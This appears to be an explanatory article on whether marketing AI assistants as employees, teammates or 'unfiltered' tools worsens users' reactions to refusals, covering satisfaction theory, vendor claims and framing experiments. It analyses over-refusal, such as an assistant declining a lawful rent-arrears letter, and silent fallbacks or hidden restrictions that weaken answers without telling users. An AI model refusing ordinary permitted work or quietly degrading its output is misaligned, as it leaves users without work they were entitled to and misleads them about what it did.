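# How the marketing of AI assistants affects users' reactions to refusals

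## Refusals, product claims and the theory of disappointed expectations

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and answers them or acts on them. Vendors market assistants as employees, tools, obedient agents or companions, among other things. *Product framing* is the role or qualities that such a description gives the product. Developers train the models inside these products to decline some requests. Whether product framing changes how users react to these refusals is a question about advertising and consumer psychology as much as about AI. Much of the relevant theory grew out of research on pens, restaurants and flu jabs.

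In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small lettings agency subscribes to a product that its vendor advertises as an "AI employee". The owner asks it to write a firm letter telling a tenant who is two months behind with the rent that the agency may go to court. The assistant replies that it can't help with threatening messages. The request was lawful, and a junior clerk could easily have written the letter. The owner is annoyed, and would probably be annoyed with any software that refused, but it is unclear whether the word "employee" made the annoyance worse.

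### How an assistant comes to decline a request

In a *trained refusal*, the model itself declines a request on grounds of safety or policy because it learned to do so in training. Developers give the model examples of requests to decline and reward it for declining similar ones. The model learns a general tendency rather than precise rules, so it also declines some requests that only resemble harmful ones. The rent letter, for example, contains a demand for money and a warning of consequences, as a blackmail note does. *Over-refusal* means declining or blocking a harmless request.

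A *safety classifier* is a smaller automated system, separate from the main model, that checks requests or outputs and can block or reroute them. A *fallback* occurs when it sends a flagged request to a less capable model, so the agency gets its letter, but a worse one. A *hidden restriction* is a safeguard that weakens the answer without notice to the user. The main model may also settle on *partial compliance*, a reply that gives general information, such as a paragraph on the stages of rent recovery, but withholds the part the owner could act on and doesn't mention any refusal.

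An engineer would group flat refusals, silent fallbacks and hidden restrictions together because all three result from policy decisions. To the owner of the agency, a flat refusal looks like unwillingness, while a silent fallback or a hidden restriction looks like poor work. Policy can therefore damage a product's reputation for competence even if no user ever learns that the policy exists.

An assistant that cannot answer is different from one that will not. An assistant cannot state the tenant's arrears if it has no access to the payment record, but if it has everything it needs and still declines, it is unwilling. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), which looks at how AI might help creative writers by refusing them, draws much the same distinction in earlier research on refusal messages, between those that appeal to ethical norms and those that give technical reasons, such as a gap in the training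 data. Assistants often blur this distinction by phrasing a policy as an inability. Research reviewed in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) has found that the wording of a refusal matters to users, so saying "can't" to mean "won't" may change how they react as well as how the refusal is recorded.

A *competence expectation* is a user's belief about what the assistant can do, and a *compliance expectation* is a belief about what it will agree to do. The two can vary independently, so someone who doubts that the assistant writes decent letters may still assume it will try.

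Some users do expect chatbots to comply. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes people on Character.AI, a service for conversation with invented characters, who took control of a story when the chatbot became too passive and expected it to follow their orders. Another user wrote a violent scene partly to find out how much the service's content moderation would allow. That user wanted compliance but also expected a limit, which is probably the more common attitude. A refusal should not disappoint users much if it comes where they already expected the limit.

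### The argument in four steps

The claim that marketing makes refusals worse joins four claims together:

1. Marketing makes a promise about the product.
2. The promise raises users' compliance expectations.
3. A refusal disconfirms those expectations.
4. The user reacts worse than someone to whom the vendor promised less.

*Disconfirmation* means the gap between what a user expected and what the user perceived. It is negative when the product falls short.

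Sellers can raise expectations that a refusal later disappoints by *overclaiming*, which means advertising a capability or result they cannot substantiate. They can also do so by accurately describing what the product can do without mentioning what it will decline to do, and this may matter more for refusals.

It is hard to establish that product claims lead users to expect obedience from an AI assistant. Descriptions do change beliefs about AI. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) found that describing an AI as autonomous made people see AI in general as more threatening. But seeing AI as a threat is different from expecting it to obey, and an autonomous AI is, if anything, one that might refuse. Buyers also discount advertising, and a vendor may promise great skill without giving anyone a reason to expect obedience.

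Expectations are also hard to measure. Castillo and Farrugia Caruana's *Unveiling Customer Expectations of Chatbot Interactions* reviewed 66 studies of customers and AI chatbots and found that the literature concentrates on perceptions during or after the conversation, with little on what customers expected beforehand. Customers who have just been refused are unlikely to recall those earlier expectations accurately.

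*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals when people turn to language models for mental health support, provides better evidence on disconfirmation itself. Participants had formed expectations before any refusal occurred, and they said that refusals often disrupted those expectations. One mental health professional, reading an account by a user who felt let down, remarked that the user seemed to have "humanoid expectations". However, these expectations seem to have come largely from using the models rather than from advertising. One man, for example, preferred the model to human professionals because he could disclose personal matters to it without fear of judgement.

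The comparison in the final step is the easiest to skip. Evidence that users dislike refusals would not show that the marketing contributed, because the agency owner could be unhappy simply about not getting the letter. To support the argument, a second owner who made the same request and got the same refusal, but bought the product under a more modest description, would have to mind less. No experiment seems to have varied the description and the refusal together, so the argument relies more on theory than one would like.

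### Oliver's model of satisfaction

The standard theory is *expectation-disconfirmation theory*, which the marketing scholar Richard Oliver set out in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980). Oliver argued that satisfaction depends on the expectation and its disconfirmation, and that satisfaction in turn influences attitudes and the intention to buy. A two-stage field study of people who did and did not get a flu shot supported the model.

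The theory of disappointed expectations draws on adaptation level theory, which holds that people judge a new experience by how far it departs from a level set by earlier experience. Oliver applied this idea to products, as Schiebler (2019) explains in *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth*, a dissertation that draws on 325 studies of disconfirmation. In his account, the prior expectation is the level, the product exceeds or falls short of it, and satisfaction is the sum of the effect of the expectation and the effect of the gap.

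In symbols, let E be the expectation and P the perceived performance, both on the same scale. Then disconfirmation is

D = P − E

and satisfaction is

S = a + b₁·E + b₂·D

where a is a baseline, b₁ is the weight of the expectation itself and b₂ is the weight of the gap. The promise enters twice. It raises E, which lifts satisfaction through b₁, and it widens any shortfall, which lowers satisfaction through b₂. Putting the first equation into the second gives

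S = a + b₂·P + (b₁ − b₂)·E

so if P stays the same, each extra point of expectation changes satisfaction by b₁ − b₂. A higher promise lowers satisfaction only if b₂ exceeds b₁.

In a hypothetical example, two buyers both rate an AI assistant's performance as 4 on a seven-point scale, but one expected a 6 and the other expected a 4.

| Weights | E | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ = 0.2, b₂ = 0.5 | 6 | −2 | a + 1.2 − 1.0 = a + 0.2 |
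| b₁ = 0.2, b₂ = 0.5 | 4 | 0 | a + 0.8 + 0 = a + 0.8 |
| b₁ = 0.5, b₂ = 0.2 | 6 | −2 | a + 3.0 − 0.4 = a + 2.6 |
| b₁ = 0.5, b₂ = 0.2 | 4 | 0 | a + 2.0 + 0 = a + 2.0 |

The higher promise lowers satisfaction by 0.6 points with the weights in the top half of the table and raises it by 0.6 points when the weights are swapped, although the product and the shortfall are the same. Both results are consistent with the theory, so a vendor cannot use the theory alone to decide whether to promise less.

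*Examining two Expectation Disconfirmation Theory Models* (Lankton and McKnight, 2012) defines a technology's performance, P, as the user's belief, after use, about how well it did on the attributes the user had expectations about. If the owner of the agency expected compliance, then P has to be perceived compliance. A questionnaire about the quality of the assistant's prose would not capture its refusal to write the rent letter, because there was no prose to rate. A P score of 4 would be generous for that one request, though it might be fair for a month in which the assistant did most of what the owner asked.

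The laboratory experiment in *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation* found that perceived performance influences satisfaction directly, in addition to the effects of expectation and disconfirmation. This adds a term in P to the equation, but the term is the same for two buyers who perceive the same performance, so the condition that b₂ must exceed b₁ still holds. The condition does change if the promise alters what people perceive. Suppose each extra point of expectation raises perceived performance by c points. The gap then grows by only 1 − c points, and a higher promise lowers satisfaction only if b₂·(1 − c) exceeds b₁. With the weights in the top half of the table, any c above 0.6 would turn the loss into a gain.

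A worse problem with putting real numbers into the equation is that Oliver and most researchers after him did not compute D by subtraction. They asked people whether the product had turned out better or worse than expected, and took the answer as D. If those answers tracked P − E, people with higher expectations should report worse disconfirmation. Schiebler's meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, found a slight correlation the other way, +.12. When researchers did the subtraction themselves, the correlation tends to be negative, as it should be. *Quantification and Moderator Analysis of Different Types of Disconfirmation Scales*, the online appendix to a newer version of that meta-analysis, lists correlations of −.17 and −.37 for two 1984 studies by Prakash and Lounsbury. So a user who tells a survey that an assistant was "worse than expected" is quite possibly just reporting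 dissatisfaction, and it is unsafe to treat the answer as a measure of how far the assistant fell short of an earlier promise.

### Assimilation and contrast

Whether b₁ or b₂ is larger restates a dispute between contrast and assimilation that predates Oliver's model. *Contrast*, which the four-step argument depends on, means that people exaggerate the difference between what they expected and what they got, so a disappointing product feels worse after a big promise than it would have without one. *Assimilation* means that people pull their judgement towards what they expected, so they judge the same product more favourably after a big promise.

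Cardozo's 1965 experiment, which opened the field, found that the effect of disappointed expectations depended on effort. Participants who had made little effort rated a pen lower if they had expected a better one. Among those who had made a large effort, the pattern reversed. Cardozo attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. People who had worked for the pen would rather think well of it than admit they had wasted their effort. A firm that has spent months fitting an "AI employee" into its office has also made a large effort, and may forgive refusals that a casual subscriber would not.

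A second explanation of assimilation, which does not rely on discomfort, is that consumers treat an expectation as a hypothesis and look for evidence that confirms it. For example, someone who has heard that an assistant writes superbly would look for good writing in its letters and rate them more highly as a result.

Most of the pooled evidence favours assimilation. Schiebler's meta-analysis, which covers 183 samples and 46,228 people, found a correlation of .29 between expectations and satisfaction. Some of that correlation is due to study design. It is .40 in surveys that measured both together after the event, and .27 in studies that recorded expectations beforehand. In the 26 experimental samples, which give the best evidence of causation, it is .18, with a 95% confidence interval from .13 to .24. This correlation is small but positive, and it would be negative if big promises backfired.

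Disconfirmation correlates far more strongly with satisfaction, at .60, but this doesn't show that b₂ is the larger weight. Correlations are not the weights in Oliver's equation, and the .60 comes mostly from studies that asked people directly whether the product beat their expectations. The correlation reached .70 in 29 of the samples and .80 in 11, as one would expect from two ways of asking the same question. Schiebler reads the figures as a reason to doubt that disconfirmation and satisfaction are distinct concepts.

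Some studies don't fit the average. *Expectancy-disconfirmation and consumer satisfaction* (Schiebler, Lee and Brodbeck, 2025), the newer version of the meta-analysis, includes in its appendix two laboratory experiments by Ross and Kraft (1983). Each had 160 participants, and in both, higher expectations went with lower satisfaction (−.16 and −.22). In an online experiment reported in the dissertation, Schiebler found that satisfaction followed the product's performance and that expectations had no effect.

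Refusals may also be more likely to produce contrast than the products in these studies. Assimilation depends on room for interpretation, and earlier experiments that Schiebler cites found it stronger when the experience was ambiguous. The owner of the agency has plenty to interpret in a mediocre letter, but almost nothing in a reply that the assistant can't help with threatening messages. In a compromise theory that Anderson tested in 1973, people assimilate small gaps between expectation and experience and contrast large ones, and the gap between "employee" and no letter at all is large for the person who needed the letter.

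If that is right, the same advertising has opposite effects on how users react to different safeguards. A big promise would make them react worse to a flat refusal, but it might make them react better to a hidden restriction or a partially compliant reply, because they have something to read generously. A vendor that advertises heavily would then have a commercial reason to prefer restrictions that users cannot see. This is an inference from studies of other goods, and nobody has tested it on assistants. The general advice to marketers in Schiebler's review is to exaggerate moderately.

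### What will happen and what should happen

The E in Oliver's equation is ambiguous, as it is throughout the literature. A *predictive expectation* is what a consumer thinks the product will deliver, while a *normative expectation* is what the consumer thinks it should deliver by some standard, such as desire, custom or fairness. In 1977 Miller had already divided expectations into four types, namely what a product will be, what it could ideally be, what it must be at a minimum and what the buyer deserves. By 2003 Santos and Boote had collected 56 definitions of expectations.

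What users predict an assistant will do when asked (their predictive expectations) can easily differ from what they think it should do (their normative expectations). After a month of use, the owner of the agency may correctly predict that the assistant will refuse any request that mentions court, yet still feel aggrieved, believing that something sold as an employee ought to write the letter. Conversely, a user who half expects a dubious request to work may find the refusal surprising but fair.

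How long any harm from marketing would last depends partly on the kind of expectation it creates. Experience corrects users' predictions quickly, so a purely predictive effect should fade after the first few refusals. Experience is much less certain to correct their sense of what they have paid for.

Predictive expectations may matter more for satisfaction than normative ones, but the evidence is weak. In Schiebler's meta-analysis, predictive expectations correlate with satisfaction at .29 and normative ones at .15. The difference just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = .051), and only 11 samples measured normative expectations. Disconfirmation of either kind is about equally correlated with satisfaction. The distinction still helps in interpreting later studies. Asking users whether they thought the assistant *would* help measures something different from asking whether it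 *should* have helped, so studies that ask different questions can get different results without either being wrong.

A vendor can gain only so much by promising less. *Attaining Satisfaction* (2011) describes a hypothetical investor who picks the lower-performing of the funds on offer, gets exactly the return he expected, and may not be pleased. According to the article, the disconfirmation model implies that he should be as satisfied as someone whose better fund also met expectations. In Oliver's equation, that is true only if b₁ is zero. When disconfirmation (D) is zero, satisfaction equals a + b₁·E, so if b₁ is positive, the person with the higher expectation (E) is more satisfied. Refusals are closely parallel. If a vendor warns customers that the assistant won't write letters about debt, and it doesn't, the warning has removed the disconfirmation. But the customer still has no letter,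 and can still judge the assistant by other standards, such as what a rival product would have done.

### Refusals as violations and as restrictions

Oliver's model concerns products, but an assistant that converses invites comparison with a person. In communication research, Judee Burgoon's *expectancy violations theory* describes how people react when someone does something unexpected. The theory began with face-to-face encounters. A First Look, the companion website to a textbook on communication theory, defines an expectancy as what people predict rather than what they want. A violation catches people's attention and makes them evaluate both the act and the person who committed it. The act's *violation valence* is how good or bad it seems, and the *communicator reward valence* covers the person's merits and power to reward or punish.

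In the case of the rent letter, the theory implies that the vendor's description matters less than one might think. The act usually matters more than who did it, and people consider the communicator's merits mainly when a violation puzzles them, as A First Look sets out. A refusal that states its reason is not very puzzling, but a sudden drop in quality from an unannounced fallback is, and a user who thinks highly of the assistant may then give it the benefit of the doubt.

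*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) sorts outcomes into four cases, according to whether they are favourable or unfavourable and expected or unexpected. The important prediction for the four-step argument is that an unexpected refusal should hurt more than an expected one, because surprise draws attention and makes the value of an outcome more salient. Marketing that leads people not to expect refusals would then make refusals hurt more.

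*Application of Expectancy Violations Theory* (Burgoon, Moody and colleagues, 2016) tested the theory on embodied agents, computer characters with a visible form, that worked with people on a decision. As the theory predicts, agents that pleasantly surprised people scored higher as task partners than any others, including humans. But negative violations produced no worse outcomes than negative confirmations, contrary to the theory. People who got a poor partner were about as dissatisfied when they had expected one as when they had expected better.

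That null result is evidence against the argument's final step, since the study compared very nearly the right groups. But it is a single study, and the agents' offence was something other than refusing, so it should lower confidence in that step without ruling it out. The evidence for the step is less direct than it looks. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) cites work by Grimes and colleagues in which violated expectations affected users' evaluations more than fulfilled ones did, but the argument needs a comparison between people who expected a bad outcome and people who got the same outcome without expecting it.

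*Psychological reactance*, a theory Jack Brehm published in 1966, explains why "will not" might be more irritating than "cannot", which the discussion so far has not explained. When people believe they are free to do something and somebody restricts it, they become motivated to regain that freedom. They get angry, argue, want the forbidden thing more and look for a way around the restriction. The reaction is stronger when the freedom is important to them and they were sure they had it. A program's refusal to write a letter it could write in effect restricts the user in this way, while a crash does not.

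The theories therefore disagree about whether the cause of a failure should matter.

| Theory | Refusal on policy grounds | Technical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver's model | Satisfaction falls with the gap in compliance | Satisfaction falls with the gap in competence; with the same weights, an equal gap costs the same |
| Assimilation | Weak if the refusal is flat, stronger if the reply complies in part | Strong where the output is poor but arguable, weak where there is none |
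| Expectancy violations | Surprise makes it worse; a stated reason settles what it means | Surprise makes it worse; users have to guess what it means |
| Reactance | Anger and attempts to get round the restriction, if users thought the choice was theirs | Frustration, with little reactance |

Researchers have begun to study reactance to chatbots. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) examines reactance to different styles of chatbot feedback. This problem is related to refusals but distinct from them, since feedback can pressure a person to change course without withholding anything.

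Reactance also suggests that framings differ in kind, depending on whether they give the buyer a freedom that a refusal can take away. In Oliver's model, they differ only in how much they promise. "Unfiltered" gives that freedom almost explicitly, so a refusal takes back what was sold. "Employee" is more ambiguous. A good human employee would refuse to forge a signature, so a buyer who takes the word seriously has some reason to accept a refusal to do wrong. That reason doesn't extend to a refusal to write a lawful rent letter, which is ordinary office work. On this view, the employee framing should do little harm when the assistant refuses something improper and much more when it over-refuses. An experiment that used only harmful requests would miss this difference.

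## What vendors say their assistants will do

Whether a refusal takes away a freedom that buyers were promised depends first on what vendors have written. Advertisements, launch pages and usage policies are good evidence about the first of the four steps, that marketing makes a promise, but poor evidence about the other three. Most of the promises in these documents are about how well the product works. Vendors rarely write that a product will do whatever the customer asks, although several use phrases that a customer could easily read that way.

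### Replacing staff

In December 2024 Artisan, a San Francisco start-up that sells software for finding and emailing potential customers, put up billboards reading "Stop Hiring Humans". PetaPixel's *Billboards Around San Francisco Urge You to 'Stop Hiring Humans'* (2024) quotes another in the series, "Artisans won't complain about work-life balance". Artisan calls its products AI employees. The best known, Ava, does part of the job of a junior salesperson who contacts strangers. In *Artisan*, its profile page on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company says its mission is to build AI employees that "can take responsibility for work" in many roles.

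Artisan's chief executive has since narrowed the claim. In *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards*, Carmichael-Jack (2026) explains that the slogan was about the tedious part of sales work, such as mass emailing and building lists, and that cold calling is still a job for people. "The product the billboard was advertising isn't doing what people assumed," Carmichael-Jack concedes. In August 2026 Artisan retired the slogan and began hiring its first human for the role. These steps correct expectations about what Ava can do, but Carmichael-Jack doesn't discuss whether Ava might decline to send an email.

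Larger vendors compare their assistants with staff more gently. In an October 2024 announcement, *New autonomous agents scale your team like never before*, Microsoft introduced ten ready-made agents for sales, service, finance and supply-chain teams. It also reported that the industrial manufacturer Honeywell equated its productivity gains from Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, with 187 extra full-time employees. That figure is based on an internal survey that 611 of 5,000 employees answered.

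Amazon went further with Amazon Connect, which began as call-centre software. In December 2025, the Amazon executive Colleen Aubrey predicted that AI teammates could become "as essential as the people sitting right next to you" (GeekWire). *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier description from Amazon Connect of the next phase of AI as "intelligent teammates". When Amazon expanded Connect into four products (SiliconANGLE, 28 April 2026), it said the principle behind them was that "AI should work like a teammate, not a tool".

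This language was common by mid-2026. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, notes that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released tools for managing teams of agents since April, and explicitly advertised many of them as digital colleagues. O'Donnell objects that the label sets unrealistic expectations of what AI can do, which is again a complaint about competence.

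### Working without supervision

Some vendors also promise that their assistants can work without supervision. Artisan's website said its product worked with "no human input", as Larkins noted in a trade publication for outdoor advertising. On another of its pages, Microsoft describes its most advanced agents as "operating independently" to create and carry out plans.

For ordinary office work, vendors probably come closest to promising compliance when they sell an agent as something the user won't have to check. In a chat, a user who gets a refusal loses a minute rewording the request. But if the owner of the lettings agency leaves an agent to send rent reminders overnight and it declines to write one, the owner doesn't find out until the morning, or until the tenant fails to pay.

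The larger vendors qualify the promise. Microsoft adds that its agents learn when to escalate to an employee, which gives a careful reader some warning that work may come back unfinished. Amazon also builds in stops, such as having recruiters approve the interview plan in its hiring product before the system contacts any candidate. But at these points a person decides whether the software may continue, and a buyer could know about all of them without suspecting that the software itself might refuse a task.

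### From "unfiltered" to "truth-seeking"

The clearest promises that an assistant will comply with requests come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. (The company has also traded as SpaceXAI, and its current terms carry the name SpaceXSI.) When it launched Grok in November 2023, xAI advertised that the chatbot would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject (Fortune, 2023). It thus used its rivals' refusals as a selling point for Grok. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, later recorded in *Grok* that the chatbot was marketed as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers".

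xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a technical document that accompanied the model in November 2025, describes input filters that reject certain requests, including those about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. Customers probably took "unfiltered" to mean that Grok had fewer filters than its competitors, since few can have expected it to help with nerve agents. That meaning is vague, so it's hard to say which refusals would break the promise.

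The wording has since become milder. When Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, the company pitched it mainly as a tool for coding and agentic work, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Musk called it "maximally truth-seeking". xAI's current sales page has the heading "The truth-seeking AI assistant" and doesn't use the word "unfiltered". The new slogan promises less, because an assistant can be truthful and still decline to answer. But xAI still invites customers to "Ask anything" on that page, and the App Store listing extends the phrase to "Ask anything and get fast, well-reasoned replies", which, read literally, is a promise to answer.

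SpaceX, which now owns the business behind Grok, gave investors a more cautious account. Its IPO prospectus listed Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes among the risks, PC Gamer reported. The law requires companies to disclose risks in a prospectus, but no similar rule seems to have applied to the sales page.

### Safety and control as selling points

Vendors also advertise limits on their assistants, but in business products these are mostly limits the customer sets. Microsoft attributes the guardrails on its agents to "maker-defined instructions, knowledge and actions", where the maker is whoever builds the agent, often the customer. Amazon promises supply-chain planners full visibility into the AI's recommendations "so you stay in control". A buyer could reasonably conclude from either text that the only limits on the product are the ones the buyer sets. Nobody at the buyer's firm chose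 the refusals trained into the model, so this kind of reassurance about safety might raise expectations that the assistant will comply.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is better known than most vendors for emphasising safety, but even it evidently regards some refusals as a defect. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) quotes the Claude 3 model card, in which Anthropic described its tests of refusals as a way to test helpfulness.

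In August 2026 xAI advertised that it doesn't use certain safeguards, writing in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), "We never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models." The benchmark charts in the same document label a competitor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, "with fallback". The promise rules out fallbacks and at least one kind of hidden restriction, but it doesn't rule out trained refusals, and the card has sections on how Grok 4.6 refuses requests about weapons and self-harm.

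This is some evidence against the earlier inference that vendors that advertise heavily have a commercial reason to prefer restrictions users cannot see. That inference assumed users would not suspect the restrictions. Once customers know that some assistants give worse answers without telling users, a vendor may gain more by promising never to do this.

This section sorts the claims by the expectation they are most likely to raise. The sorting relies on judgement because none of these vendors has published research on how customers understood the claims.

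| Promise | Example | Expectation it mainly raises | What a refusal would contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces or joins staff | "Stop Hiring Humans"; "like a teammate, not a tool" | Competence | Little, unless the buyer assumes that AI staff never object |
| Works unsupervised | "no human input" | Competence and compliance | The assurance that nobody has to check |
| Few or no filters | "unfiltered answers" | Compliance | The claim itself |
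| Safety through customer control | "maker-defined instructions" | Compliance, within limits the buyer sets | The belief that the buyer sets all the limits |
| No hidden downgrades | "never silently downgrade" | Competence | Nothing, if the refusal is open |

### Sales pages beside the vendors' rules

The owner of the lettings agency might want to know what Grok will decline to do before paying for it. The sales page describes search, reasoning, voice and image generation, but neither it nor the App Store listing mentions refusals or filters. The App Store listing links to the terms of service and the privacy policy, but not to the usage policy.

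SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 27 October, refers to that policy and warns that output may be inaccurate, offensive or unsuitable for the intended purpose. The terms make users responsible for anything Grok does autonomously on their behalf and tell them to evaluate output, "including using human review and supervision", before relying on it. The advertisements, by contrast, depict an unattended agent. Payments are non-refundable except where the law requires otherwise, so a customer who subscribes and then gets an unwelcome refusal may have no way to get the money back.

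SpaceXSI (2026) opens its usage policy, which took effect on 14 August, by saying that it aims "to maximize your control over how you use our Service". It then lists prohibited uses, from fraud to weapons development, and warns that violations could lead to account suspension or termination. The company also tells customers to respect its guardrails and forbids jailbreaking, which means wording prompts to get around a model's safeguards. The policy doesn't state that Grok sometimes refuses requests, though an attentive reader could infer it from these last two rules.

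A usage policy is still a rough guide to what a model will refuse. Stanford CRFM found that many developers say they train models on human feedback partly to secure compliance with their policies. In Meta's report on Llama 2, for instance, the risks that this training was meant to reduce closely match the uses prohibited by the model's licence. But a model may not refuse every request related to a prohibited use. SpaceXSI prohibits high-stakes automated decisions about people's housing, so an agency that let Grok choose its tenants would break the policy. Grok might not refuse to compare two applicants, though, because xAI's published rule for refusals depends on intent to break the law.

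That rule is in technical documents that few customers will look for. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sets out a "basic refusal policy", under which the company trains and instructs its public models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes posing a risk of severe harm to others. Separate filters return a brief message declining to answer on a narrow set of biological and chemical topics. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) describes a broader rule. The company trains the model to decline when a request shows "a clear intent to violate the law", but to avoid over-refusal on sensitive or controversial subjects.

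The later rule would cover a landlord's request for help locking out a tenant without a court order, which is illegal in many places, but the earlier one might not. Neither rule covers the rent letter, so if Grok refused to write it, the landlord could point to xAI's document and call the refusal a mistake.

The system card also reports how often Grok assisted with requests that violated xAI's safety policy. In chat the rate was 0.00, and it rose only to 0.01 when users tried to jailbreak the model. Grok was noticeably more compliant when acting as an agent, with a rate of 0.30 on AgentHarm, a test that gives an AI agent explicitly malicious tasks such as fraud. xAI gives no figure in the card for how often Grok declines harmless requests, which the owner of a lettings agency would want to know.

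The owner could find out more easily by using Grok, which is free to try. The owner might learn more from a week of trial use than from all of these documents, but only if they happened to ask for something the model declines. Someone who tests an assistant on property descriptions may not get to the awkward letters until after subscribing.

For the three business products, the limits that vendors mention in their sales texts are of other kinds.

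| Product | What the vendor offers | Limits the vendor mentions | Would a buyer learn of refusals before paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | An assistant that can be asked anything | Prohibited uses in the usage policy; refusals in technical documents | From the technical documents or a free trial, but not from the sales page |
| Microsoft's agents | Agents that work on behalf of a person or team | Guardrails set by the maker; data security; administrators' controls | Not from the announcement |
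| Amazon Connect | AI teammates that learn how the business works | Human approval at certain steps | Not from the launch page |
| Artisan's Ava | An AI employee for sales | Cold calling stays with people | Not from the chief executive's essay |

A company that buys Microsoft's or Amazon's agents is unlikely to rely on a launch page alone. Amazon says customers such as United Airlines went from a first idea to live use in as little as three months, and a firm that spends three months on set-up will probably encounter some refusals during that time. The gap between how assistants are advertised and how they behave is therefore likely to matter more for individual subscribers and small firms, which buy quickly.

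### Does "employee" imply obedience?

The argument that marketing AI assistants as staff makes users react worse to refusals usually rests on the assumption that employees do as they are told. If buyers expected an "AI employee" to refuse sometimes, as a good human employee does, the term would prepare them fairly well for refusals. "Tool" would then be the worse word, because people don't expect a tool to object to a request.

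Vendors that present their assistants as employees are selective about which parts of employment they include. Artisan's billboards advertised an AI employee that doesn't complain about work-life balance, whose camera is never "not working" on Zoom, and which, in a later version of the campaign, doesn't come to work hungover. All three jokes are about reliability and working conditions, but a buyer could easily conclude that the appeal of an AI employee is that it never objects. Artisan didn't advertise an employee that would lie to a customer, and a worker who never complains about the hours might still refuse to do so.

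Amazon describes something closer to a human colleague. The company writes that when colleagues notice you're stuck, "they speak up", and its products are supposed to do the same. That prepares buyers for software that takes some initiative. But in Amazon's examples, teammates speak up only to help with what the user already wants, and none refuses to help with a plan they think is wrong. Artisan's mission of AI employees that take responsibility for work would, if anything, prepare buyers for refusals, because someone who is really responsible for a piece of work must sometimes refuse to do it badly or illegally.

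Buyers may not apply the norms of human employment at all. Wiles and colleagues conclude from their experiment with managers that people treat an "AI employee" as neither a tool nor a human worker. If it is a category of its own, what people expect of it depends on what vendors and employers have told them about it, and can't be inferred from the dictionary meaning of "employee". The documents support only the claim that the word is ambiguous about refusals by itself, and suggests obedience when the advertisement emphasizes how little trouble the AI will be.

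### Who saw the claims, and how typical they are

Documents don't show who read a claim or believed it. The most famous sentence in Artisan's campaign, for example, was aimed largely at people who would never buy the product. Carmichael-Jack said the main purpose was for people to photograph the billboards and share them, according to The Post Millennial, citing the New York Post. In the 2026 essay, Carmichael-Jack credits the $2 million campaign with billions of impressions and millions of dollars in annual recurring revenue. If that is right, some people who saw the slogan became customers, but most of the impressions must have gone to people who were amused or offended and bought nothing.

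There is even less evidence that users believe these claims. In the App Store, one Grok user praised its "maximum truth-seeking" approach as refreshing "compared to more censored alternatives", so at least one customer had picked up both the slogan and the contrast with rivals. But the usage limit spoiled the product for that reviewer. This is only one anecdote, and it doesn't concern a refusal.

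The examples are also unlikely to be typical. Artisan first tried slogans such as "Be more productive", which attracted little attention. The provocative ones made the news, so they are still easy to find two years later, and any collection of AI slogans drawn from press coverage will over-represent extreme ones. xAI is unusual too, because it built Grok's early reputation on answering what other assistants would not.

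No systematic content analysis of advertisements for AI assistants seems to exist. Such a study would define a population of advertisements, draw a sample, and have at least two people independently code each one for what it promises and whether it mentions refusals. Stanford CRFM's work covers usage policies rather than advertising. The closest available figure comes from the survey by Wiles and colleagues, in which 31% of 1,261 human resources and finance managers said that their organisation's leaders present AI as employees or teammates. This measures how employers describe AI to their staff, but it suggests that many people who use an "AI employee" heard the phrase from their own management, whatever the vendor's advertisement said.

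## Experiments that change how an assistant is described

Researchers can test whether a description changes users' reactions by giving everyone the same assistant but describing it differently to different groups. If the groups react differently, the description is the likely cause. These experiments can test the argument's second step, that a promise raises expectations, and part of the fourth, that people react worse after a bigger promise.

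### Do descriptions raise expectations?

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that most closely resembles a vendor's choice of slogan. Participants were asked to plan a trip from Montreal with a chatbot, choosing a hotel and flights both ways. Customer-support workers secretly typed the chatbot's replies, a method known as a Wizard of Oz study. Before the chat, four groups read that the bot was modelled on a character. A "trained professional travel assistant" and a "shrewd travel executive" suggested high competence, while a "toddler" and an "inexperienced teenager" suggested low competence. A fifth group read no description. The workers didn't know which group a participant was in, so they couldn't adjust their replies to match the description.

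Participants first rated how usable they expected the chatbot to be, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.41 with a low-competence label, 3.10 with a high-competence label that presented it as a professional, and 2.99 with no label. Compared with no label, the low-competence label lowered expectations by 0.58 points, while the high-competence label raised them by only 0.11, which could easily be due to chance.

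If the same is true of today's assistants, buyers will have similarly high expectations whether a vendor calls its product a professional or says nothing. Years of advertising for AI in general may have helped create those expectations, along with films and experience of earlier chatbots. An experiment with a single label can't detect that influence, because people in every group would have absorbed it beforehand. The result is therefore better evidence against blaming one vendor's slogan than against blaming the industry's advertising as a whole.

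A human name and face had a larger effect. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues asked online participants to imagine a problem with a camera purchase and then take it to a scripted customer-service chatbot. The chatbot was either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a face and wrote in the first person. On a seven-point scale, participants expected more of Jamie than of the plain chatbot (5.50 versus 4.94 in one experiment and 5.34 versus 4.53 in another).

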